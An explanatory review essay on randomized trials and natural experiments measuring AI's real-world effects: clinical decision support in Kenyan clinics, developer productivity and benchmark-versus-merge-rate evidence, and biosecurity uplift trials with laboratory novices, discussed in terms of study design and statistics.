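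In early 2025 Penda gave the AI Consult tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Doctors from outside Penda rated the notes from a random sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

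These results have a construct validity problem because the doctors saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used patients' health as the main outcome. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days, and experts judged whether treatment had failed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (interval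 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour AI, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. Officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients in the analysis at one clinic, but only 90 of 675 at another. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw comparison is unfair.

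Notes improved, as in the earlier study. The odds that an expert would agree that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that its effect on patients was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 and one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

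Individual cases can give a very different impression. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She may well be right, but most patients at these clinics have more ordinary problems, so a few important catches would barely change the average.

How an employer introduces a tool can also affect the result. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer serious alerts unresolved than the control group, for whom the tool ran without showing its alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians with AI Consult and told them how they compared with their colleagues, and they began to act on more of the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives of this kind. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts from their trial, officers followed the advice fully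 in 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%.

### Why the results differ

METR's first trial and the company trials found opposite effects, but they differed in so many ways that both results could be right. Tasks took 19% longer in METR's trial, which means about 16% fewer tasks an hour, while Cui and colleagues found 26% more.

The simplest difference is the tool. A developer can ignore a bad autocomplete suggestion in a second. Cursor's chat and agent functions can do far more, but the developer has to write instructions, wait, and check a longer piece of code. When the output is often wrong, this can take more time than it saves. The net effect on time should improve as agents become more reliable, which would fit the direction of METR's later figures.

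Experience probably matters too. METR's developers were experts on their own projects, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. In the company trials, less experienced developers gained more from Copilot. An expert who already knows which line to change gains little from a suggestion that might save a new employee an hour of searching.

The trials also measured different outcomes. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within one company. That is plausible for an autocomplete tool, but less so for agents that can produce whole pull requests. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard on more than 700 companies. After the companies introduced agents, pull requests rose by 23%, but the rate at which staff closed tasks in their planning systems didn't change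 significantly. Reviewing took longer, which may have cancelled out the time saved in writing. The study wasn't randomized, but it shows that pull requests can increase without a matching increase in finished work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI, as measured by merged pull requests. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, and this target gives engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests.

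Better notes with AI Consult don't necessarily mean healthier patients, just as more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Intermediate results like these are easier to measure because they change quickly and often. Final outcomes matter more, but they depend on many things AI doesn't affect, such as whether a patient takes the medicine.

No trial has yet varied the tool, the workers' experience and the type of task separately, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the results. Averaging those results into one general figure for AI's effect on productivity would therefore be a mistake.

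### When people won't work without AI

METR's recruitment problem will probably become more common as more people depend on AI. METR lists six other ways to study developers, but most lack at least one of the first trial's main strengths, which were real work, random assignment and tasks that developers defined in advance.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people may agree to go without AI and keep to the rules | A few days may not represent months of work; higher pay limits the size of the trial |
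| Observational data, such as project records and AI transcripts | Nobody has to give up AI, so the data can cover heavy users | No random control group, so selection bias returns |
| Questionnaires and studies of how people spend their time | They are cheap and reach people who would refuse a trial | They may depend on beliefs about time saved, which were wrong in the first trial |
| Fixed tasks set by researchers | Developers can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most | The work is less realistic, and people can still refuse to take part |
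| Tests of AI working alone | They need no control group of people | They miss how people choose, check and correct the AI's work |
| Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial | Developers have less reason to hold back particular tasks | Even fewer heavy users will join; differences between developers make the result less precise |

Higher pay is the most direct way to reduce refusals, but hourly pay may not be enough. The developer who faced 20 hours of work instead of two would have been paid for all 20, but would still have lost more than two working days. Fixed tasks avoid this problem because they don't delay the developer's own work, but the choice of task can decide the result. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI made developers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. Such a task is probably common in a model's training data and unlike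 most professional work.

Randomizing developers instead of tasks would also help with agents that run in parallel. Researchers could compare what each developer finished in a month, and they wouldn't have to work out how her hours were divided between tasks. But they would then have to count finished work, which brings back the problem with pull requests.

Employers can control access to an AI tool in ways that outside researchers can't. Penda controlled which clinical officers saw AI Consult through their logins, so no one in the control group could switch it on. But Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. A staged rollout, like the manufacturer's, may be easier for staff to accept because everyone eventually gets the tool, but it leaves less time to compare the groups. Some of the manufacturer's teams got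 access only six weeks before others, and its estimate was the least precise of the three. Employers also have to run such trials before staff come to rely on the tool, when they have had little time to learn how to use it.

Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who has access to AI, don't need volunteers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) mentions studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which took the tool away from both enthusiasts and sceptics. But researchers can't choose when such an event happens or which tool it affects, and some people will find a way around a ban.

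A trial could also give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. Heavy users would have much less reason to refuse to take part, and an employer whose staff all use AI already may find the result more useful. But the trial would measure only the difference between the models, not how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

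## Whether benchmark scores predict finished work

A trial in which everyone uses AI and only the model varies could show whether a higher benchmark score means more finished work. A US export control directive created something close to such a trial in June 2026. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and the directive cut off every customer's access to it from 12 June until 1 July.

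Yining Hua of Harvard University used this 19-day suspension as a natural experiment in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of its users switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2%. If that 10.8-point gap matters in everyday programming, the same developers should have finished less work during the suspension than before and after it.

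### The Fable 5 suspension

Hua studied pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on GitHub, a site where programmers share and collaborate on code. *Merging* a pull request adds the change to the project's main code. Anyone with the right permission can do this, often including the person who proposed the change. The main measure was the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can add a line to a developer's work that names the model used. This let Hua identify 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and never named Fable 5.

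| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the 297 developers' pull requests naming it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | None |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% |

The gaps between the periods are deliberate, because a pull request opened just after a switch may contain code from the previous model.

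Hua used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the Fable 5 users' merge rate with the change in the other developers' rate over the same days. Hua did this for both periods when the model was available and averaged the results. The calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between developers, such as how strict their projects are.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the two weeks before the release. Nobody had Fable 5 in either period, so the two groups should have changed by the same amount. Their changes differed by −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). That interval includes zero, as expected, but differences as large as the main estimate can evidently arise without Fable 5.

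Developers with access to Fable 5 didn't use it for everything. Averaged over the two periods, access raised the share of their pull requests that used the model by about 54 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by 0.54, much as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives a gain of about 2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0).

For five ordinary upgrades, Hua also compared the same developers' pull requests from the week before release and the week after. The comparison covers 1,208 developers, with anyone who switched at two upgrades counted twice.

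| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The combined change in merge rate was −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). The five consecutive falls look worse than they are, because developers who kept their old model also had slightly lower merge rates after most releases, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after the first of these upgrades. In a slightly different set of six upgrades, developers who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%).

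### A measure with little room to rise

The merge rate is a weak test of whether a better model helps, because it was already so high. During the suspension, 91.8% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 8.2 points. The top of the interval, 4.3 points, is less than half the benchmark gain of 11 points, but it would mean that Fable 5 prevented about half of the failures that would otherwise have occurred. There was even less room for improvement before the upgrades, when about 84% of the developers who switched had no unmerged pull requests from the previous week.

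A merge is also weak evidence of code quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. So most merges show only that the author was satisfied. If one developer accepts Fable 5's first attempt, and another spends two hours correcting Opus 4.8 until it produces the same code, both merge the result and the two models have the same merge rate.

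Hua acknowledges both problems and reports some measures with more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests merged within an hour, and access to Fable 5 changed that share by 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8). Around the upgrades, about 19% of the pull requests that went through automatic checks failed at least one, and switching to the newer model changed that share by +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). The result for automatic checks is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on the author's opinion. But an agent can often run the same checks and fix the failures before the developer opens a pull request, which would again hide the extra work.

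Timing is another weakness. Fable 5 had been out for only three days when the suspension began, so users had little time to find out which harder jobs it could handle. When it came back, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. Its return also coincided with a US holiday and the release of another Anthropic model.

The data are also sparse, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description. Of the 253 Fable 5 users who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened any that mentioned Claude. Hua repeated the analysis on all the developers' pull requests and got an estimate of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3), but so few of these named Fable 5 that any real effect would be heavily diluted.

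The study rules out a large rise in the share of pull requests that developers merge in the first days or weeks with a better model. It does not show whether such a model saves time, handles harder jobs or writes code that needs fewer repairs later. The weekly count is also compatible with a 10% rise in output, which in a company of 100 programmers would be like hiring ten more. The title's claim that higher-scoring models did not get more work done is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

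Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. In an Anthropic survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. If Hua is right, the extra problems that Fable 5 solved on SWE-Bench Pro were harder than the jobs people gave it, and the benefit would appear only when developers handed over harder work. The pull request descriptions showed no sign of harder work after the upgrades, but one week may be too soon to see it.

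Ranking models by merge rate would not be a good substitute for a benchmark. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, those naming Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 percentage points higher than those naming Fable 5. Much of that lead came from who was using each model. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and could easily have been chance.

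### Between a model's answer and an accepted result

A model can do well on its own and still not help its user. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used chatbots were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing a course of action, partly because information got lost in their exchanges with the chatbots.

Expertise doesn't always prevent this loss. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model performed strongly alone. The students in the rheumatology trial, however, improved a great deal, so a hospital can't tell from a model's own score which of these results to expect.

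In programming, the person who requests work is often not the person who decides whether to accept it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models. They came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark that OpenAI has stopped recommending, and weren't told whether each pull request was written by AI or a person.

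Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its attempts accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores on the automatic tests were about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

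Some of the rejected code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something elsewhere, or didn't fix the original problem despite passing the tests. The reviewers worked without the projects' usual automatic tools, which made the exercise less realistic. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that AI can't produce acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The single attempt may also explain why maintainers rejected so much AI code while nearly all of the pull requests in the Fable 5 study were merged. Developers in that study could correct the code before opening a pull request, and most of them then approved it themselves. The quality problems may have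 slowed them down without preventing merges, and similar problems could have contributed to the slowdown in METR's first trial, when the best models already solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people produced with AI in open-source projects and found that most closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's existing code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A high acceptance rate in such projects may reflect a lack of checking as much as good code.

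### Between accepted code and software in use

Even good code has to wait for people to review it, combine it with other work and release it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, examines this process at one company, where the chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

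The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month in April 2026, 2.09 times as many as the 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI did not cause all of this increase. He et al. compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came when a developer first used AI, and the rest built up over the following months. Two other methods gave smaller effects, neither of them statistically significant at the 5% level.

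The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. Larger pull requests don't necessarily achieve more, though.

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company handed much of this work to AI reviewers.

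| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But this measure would miss many faults, including code that works but will be hard to maintain. The extra output also became expensive, with monthly spending on Claude Code rising from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

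These records show another problem with using the merge rate to measure productivity. The share of pull requests merged into the company's code fell from 91% to 85% while output per developer doubled. Someone who watched only the merge rate would have concluded that productivity was falling slightly.

One company's records can't show whether more code leads to more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this among more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

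| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for people to use) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as reviewing or planning. If the earlier output grows by a factor A while the human work stays the same, this stage's output grows by a factor of:

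[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output. A value of 0.5 means a 1% increase in code initially raises the stage's output by 0.5%. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. The researchers estimate that σ is 0.25, which is low, so ρ is −3.

Suppose θ is 0.5. Doubling the amount of code then raises the stage's output by 21%:

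[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 1.21

Ten times as much code raises the amount of finished work by 26%, and more code cannot raise it further because reviewers have become the limit. A modest improvement in reviewing could then be worth more than another large improvement in writing code. In practice, people can move from writing to reviewing, so the limit is less rigid than the formula suggests.

Bottlenecks may be only part of the explanation. AI may write longer code for the same job, in which case much of the 17-fold increase was not additional work. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would not measure. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they were about to start a large project, which could have raised their output even without AI. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing developers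 with similar recent activity and running the same analysis on tools without AI, but they couldn't remove it as randomization would.

Across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, new apps became more common after mid-2025, though the increase varied between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones. The data can't separate these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for themselves.

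### The case for benchmarks

Benchmark scores still carry some signal about finished work, and METR says it does not claim otherwise. In its results, both the test scores and the share of solutions that maintainers accepted rose considerably from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, more solutions passed the tests, but many of these failed on code quality, and acceptance hardly rose.

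The most direct evidence that better models help people comes from an experiment by Merali, which Hua cites. People did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with models of different abilities, and each year of model progress cut the time they needed by about 8%. The researcher set the tasks, so they may not resemble the participants' own work. But unlike the merge rate, the experiment measured how long the work took.

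Evidence from ordinary programming supports the same conclusion. Hua also cites a study that compared projects written in Python with projects written in R around a June 2022 upgrade to GitHub Copilot, and found that contributions to the Python projects rose afterward. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects they measured followed the timing of major model launches, and that each generation of tools added to developers' output. But those generations differed in more than their models. An agent that can edit files and run tests may help more than autocomplete even if both use the same model.

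Estimating a release's effect from timing alone can also mislead. When He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three model releases, they added a fake one in August 2025, a month without a launch. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because AI use in the company was rising so steadily that any date would have looked like a turning point. Demirer and colleagues had far more developers who adopted tools at different times, so their result is less vulnerable to this problem but not immune.

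Scores on one benchmark can also predict scores on another. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares scores on automatically generated tests for individual occupations with scores on GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. This suggests that the two kinds of test measure something in common, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring model makes an accountant or a nurse more productive, because neither test includes a person using the model at work.

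Merali's result and the Fable 5 study conflict less than they first seem to. Anthropic's Opus line went through four upgrades between February and September 2026, from 4.6 to 5.5, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 53.4% to 89.9%. If a year of such progress saves 8% of people's time, each upgrade might save about 2%. Savings that small could add up over several years, but a single one wouldn't show up in weekly counts with a margin of error of several percent either way. Scores may therefore be a reasonable guide to the direction of progress over years, but a poor one for comparing successive models.

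A company choosing between two recent models would probably learn more from testing both on a few dozen of its own tasks than from a ten-point lead on a public benchmark. Its engineers could record how long they spent on each task, including corrections, and colleagues could review the results without knowing which model was used.

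## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous work

Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Companies test their models on biology before release, and the best models beat experts on some tests. But a novice may not be able to use a model's answers. The novice has to ask the right question, notice if the answer is wrong, and then carry out the work. Laboratory work also depends on *tacit knowledge*, such as how healthy cells look, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Researchers therefore run randomized trials with novices to measure *uplift*, or how much a model helps them do the work.

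AI can help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise answered biology questions and did related programming tasks, but did not have to carry out experiments. With AI, their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

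### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody could combine the results into something harmful. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed.

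Hong and colleagues gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the web and to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the web. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The researchers *preregistered* the trial, meaning they recorded their plans before it began. Their main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks.

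Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference starts from its *standard error*, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by luck:

difference = 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) = 0.038, or 3.8 points

95% interval = −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points

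This formula assumes that the differences found in repeated trials would form a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only nine successes in total. One more success in the AI group would have almost eliminated the difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues use a method that works better with small numbers and get an interval from −9.9 to +6.9 points. They had planned a significance test that made the same assumption, but replaced it before they learned who was in which group.

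The upper end of the interval, a gain of 6.9 points, matters most for safety. It would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, roughly doubling the number of novices able to do the work. The trial gives no evidence that AI helped people finish, but it doesn't rule out a gain that large.

### What the trial could have missed

A trial's *statistical power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. It depends on the number of participants and, in a trial like this one, on how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people in each group would give 90% power, but they expected far more successes than they got.

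| Share completing the three central tasks | Web only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the 6.6% success rate observed without AI, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a rate of about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17%). If AI had raised the rate to 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three. By a standard formula, detecting that increase with 90% power would take about 440 people in each group, all of whom would need laboratory space for eight weeks.

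Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to AI. For instance, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could still be due to chance, although it was larger among the people who attended nearly every session.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from tasks that many people completed can inform the estimates for tasks that few completed. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true figure has a 95% probability of being in that range. The probability that AI helps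 at all is about 85%.

The estimate of 1.4 reasonably summarizes a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than a preregistered result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. An average over tasks can also hide differences between them. For example, AI may help novices grow cells but not help with a harder step that stops most of them.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so one early lead can be counted several times. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started, which might have led to more successes if they had had more than eight weeks.

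The records suggest some reasons why AI didn't help more. The models often gave wrong details for one of the central tasks. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual techniques. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. By the end, the AI group thought AI was less helpful than they had in the second week, while the other group had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

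### Statistical tests or close observation

Researchers disagree about what such trials are for. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that these trials should not aim for statistical significance. In their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the web, and five could use only the web.

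Each person had up to two attempts, and an expert gave brief help to anyone who got stuck. Four of the five people with AI finished the procedure, compared with three of the five without it. A final chemical test found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other group. A difference of one person is very weak evidence of whether AI helped.

Romero-Severson and colleagues think this will usually be so, because novices vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer a detailed record of what people do, including each mistake and how they respond to it. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The resulting confusion gave the researchers an idea for a safeguard that they would not have got from a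 success rate alone. A model could refuse to give novices instructions for operating specific laboratory equipment.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets out 33 guidelines, gives statistical tests a much larger role. These tests produce a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI made no difference. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, but the guidelines set the limit at 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect. They also warn against studies in which researchers can choose among many analyses because they didn't specify one in advance. If a tool has no effect, a researcher who checks 20 separate outcomes should expect about one to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

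The Los Alamos pilot was too small to meet the stricter standard. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008. Hong and colleagues' results for growing cells would not meet that standard either.

A p-value limit of 0.005 makes false claims of an effect rarer but real effects harder to detect. In the earlier example, the number of people needed in each group would rise from about 440 to about 760. That increase is reasonable in a trial of a new drug, where a false positive could put a useless product on the market. In a trial of dangerous assistance, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. A government worried about weapons would probably do better to ask how large an effect the data can rule out than to wait for a p-value below 0.005.

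The two approaches overlap. The guidelines also favour estimates with confidence intervals over yes-or-no verdicts, and Hong and colleagues combined a preregistered test with chat records and detailed tracking of each task. Observation can show how AI helps or misleads a novice, but not how often this changes the outcome.

Trials need large samples even when researchers observe participants closely. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest including at least 100 people in the AI group to observe a kind of success that occurs about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing it at least once is only about 63%. If one person did succeed, researchers would still need a control group to judge whether she could have done it without AI.

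### Changing models, cheating and missing attackers

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in subjects including biology, cybersecurity and medicine. Half of the 16 studies they discussed had 110 participants or fewer. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

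The product can change during the trial, which is the problem with the least precedent in other fields. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests although its name was the same. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some of them get it, people in the same group are receiving different treatments. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result doesn't describe any single model. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want companies to keep fixed versions available for the length of a study.

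People in the control group may also use AI when they shouldn't. This is a bigger risk than in most drug trials, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate would rise to 12.5%, and the measured gain would be 7.5 percentage points instead of 10.

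Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis didn't change the conclusions. Other researchers suggest an amnesty at the end of a study, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay.

Blocking AI completely creates a different difficulty, because ordinary web searches now often include it. Researchers have to decide whether to compare a new model with a web without AI or with the tools people already have. The second comparison is more realistic, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of five successive models raised novices' success rate by 20% over the one before, no single trial would look alarming, but novices would end up about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

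Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they study students, professionals or other volunteers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and didn't let them study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might practise for months, which could make AI more useful to him, or less useful if he learned the skills without it. But the volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret. These differences affect how many people succeed, and nobody knows whether they make the measured effect of AI too high or too low. Higher rewards might make volunteers more like attackers, but they would also give the control group more reason to cheat.

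Skill with AI is another difference. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from AI today but much more after using it for six months. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training before the trial, which may not be enough to get the best out of a model. A trial can measure what people achieve with AI now, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what people might achieve over the next few years.

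Even a large and well-run trial covers only a few of the ways to cause harm. If AI doesn't help with one procedure, it may still help with another. An average effect can also fail to show how much AI helps the rare person who is both capable and determined, whom a government may care about more than the typical novice.

### Decisions about models that are already newer

Hong and colleagues ended their trial on 22 August 2025 and published the results almost six months later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, so neither company could have used the trial to decide whether those models were safe to release.

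Among older trials, a positive result is more useful than a negative one. If a trial shows that an older model helped novices do something dangerous, a more capable successor will probably help at least as much, unless it has better safeguards. But a successor might help even if the older model didn't. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from the most advanced models, partly because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

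Companies can get results sooner by running shorter trials on models they haven't released. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including several by developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.

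Anthropic's trial was about acquiring and planning biological weapons, so its scores don't measure success in the laboratory. It could reveal a risk that Hong and colleagues' trial would miss, since an attacker also needs a plan, but it could overstate the danger if people can't carry out the plans they write. The framework's comparison of studies lists no significance test for the two ratios, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference between the models is due to chance.

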